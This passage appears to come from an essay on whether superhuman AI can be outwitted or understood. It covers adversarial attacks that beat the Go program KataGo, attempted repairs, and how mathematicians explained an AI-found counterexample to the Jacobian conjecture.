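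KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it searched 4,096 steps a move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any person. Searching further helped, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million steps a move, which take over an hour even on expensive home hardware.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat human amateurs, and those amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because Elo assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Smooth rating curves like the ones in Hex could therefore fail to show such a weakness at all.

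Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues also put a version through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and built a strong Go program on a transformer, a different type of network. They then trained attackers against each repaired program. With 65,536 search steps a move, the results were:

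| Repair | Games lost to an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The first two repairs worked well against attacks the program had already encountered, and they made new ones harder to find. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 steps a move, but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, in variants a person would find no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually solve the problem.

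The cause is uncertain. KataGo's developer suggested that its network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The transformer lost too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that practises only against a copy of itself may rarely meet an opponent who builds around a ring, so training may never correct the way it judges such groups. Similarly, the agent in Leike and Hutter's example never tried the action that would have corrected its error.

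The no-free-lunch theorem leads us to expect blind spots in any learner, however capable. KataGo's blind spot is harder to explain if superhuman minds belong to a regime where weaker minds can no longer outwit them, since an expert can exploit it and a novice can learn to avoid it. Pluralists can also cite this case, because a person needs only a short explanation to understand the danger to a ring of stones, while KataGo still misjudges it after training on many examples. The two therefore probably judge the safety of a group in different ways. These results fit a theory in which human and artificial minds share limits but use different mechanisms.

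KataGo doesn't learn during play, so under Pei Wang's definition it is skilled but not intelligent. A superhuman mind that learned from each defeat might fall for a trick only once.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics offers a different test, because a machine can produce a new result that people can then try to understand. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he found it using the company's language model Fable 5.

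The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Such a rule is locally reversible if inputs that are close together but different always give different outputs. The conjecture was that a rule that is locally reversible everywhere must be reversible as a whole. Squaring is consistent with this. It isn't reversible as a whole, because it turns both 3 and −3 into 9, and it isn't locally reversible at zero, because numbers just above and just below zero, such as 0.01 and −0.01, can have the same square.

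The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The rule is locally reversible wherever a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero, and here it is always −2. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all become (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could recover the input from the output. A reader can check this by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the example with a proof-checking program.

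Checking that the example works does not explain why it works. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant could have had well over a thousand terms that vary with x, y and z, and all of them cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree as the example has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The example therefore looked like a "massive miracle", and Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

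A geometric explanation soon followed, and Tao's post, dated 21 July, retells it in simpler terms. The rule turns out to be a form of multiplication. A linear expression times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) arises in three ways:

- (t − 1) times (t² − 5t + 6);
- (t − 2) times (t² − 4t + 3);
- (t − 3) times (t² − 3t + 2).

Three different inputs give the same output, so multiplication is not reversible as a whole. But a slight change to the cubic moves its roots, here 1, 2 and 3, only slightly, so someone who knows that the linear factor had a root near 1 can still tell which factor it was. Once the scale of the two factors is fixed, multiplication is therefore locally reversible wherever they have no root in common.

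The rest of the argument restricts these pairs of factors to a three-dimensional set and shows that polynomial formulas can convert that set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this step by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI did not explain its answer. They account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but leave the numbers in front of them as an open problem. Tao's version also derives those numbers.

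Most of the mystery about the counterexample disappeared within days, which supports Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever another mind discovers. If superhuman mathematics followed principles we couldn't grasp, we might expect correct results to stay mysterious however long people studied them. But this is an easy case, because the counterexample fits on three lines. Tao also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so the explanation was partly a joint effort. His explanation also doesn't cover how Fable found the counterexample.

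People also disagree about how much a result is worth before anyone understands it. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports on the unease the discovery caused. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes a comment that the mathematician Stephen Smale considered the problem important because solving it would reveal more about how nature is structured. By that standard, the three lines were only a start, and the geometric explanation contributed more.

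### Human work and clear answers

AI systems have built on human mathematics. In September 2026, two teams using AI announced results on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, allow part of a fluid to begin flowing infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy devised by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. We should be less surprised that people can follow a machine's argument if the machine learned to argue from people. AlphaZero is a better test because it had no human games to learn from, but people still wrote the rules of chess and decided what counts as winning.

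Games and mathematics also have unusually clear answers. A game has a winner, and a proof-checking program either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a program can practise on millions of examples and people can recognise a superhuman result. The language models that do this mathematics still make mistakes with simple pictures. Vinge was writing about human affairs, where feedback is slow and events can't be rerun. If a superhuman machine recommended a tax reform, people might wait ten years to see its effects, and they would never see what would have happened without it. Our theories could be wrong about such a machine for a long time before anyone noticed.
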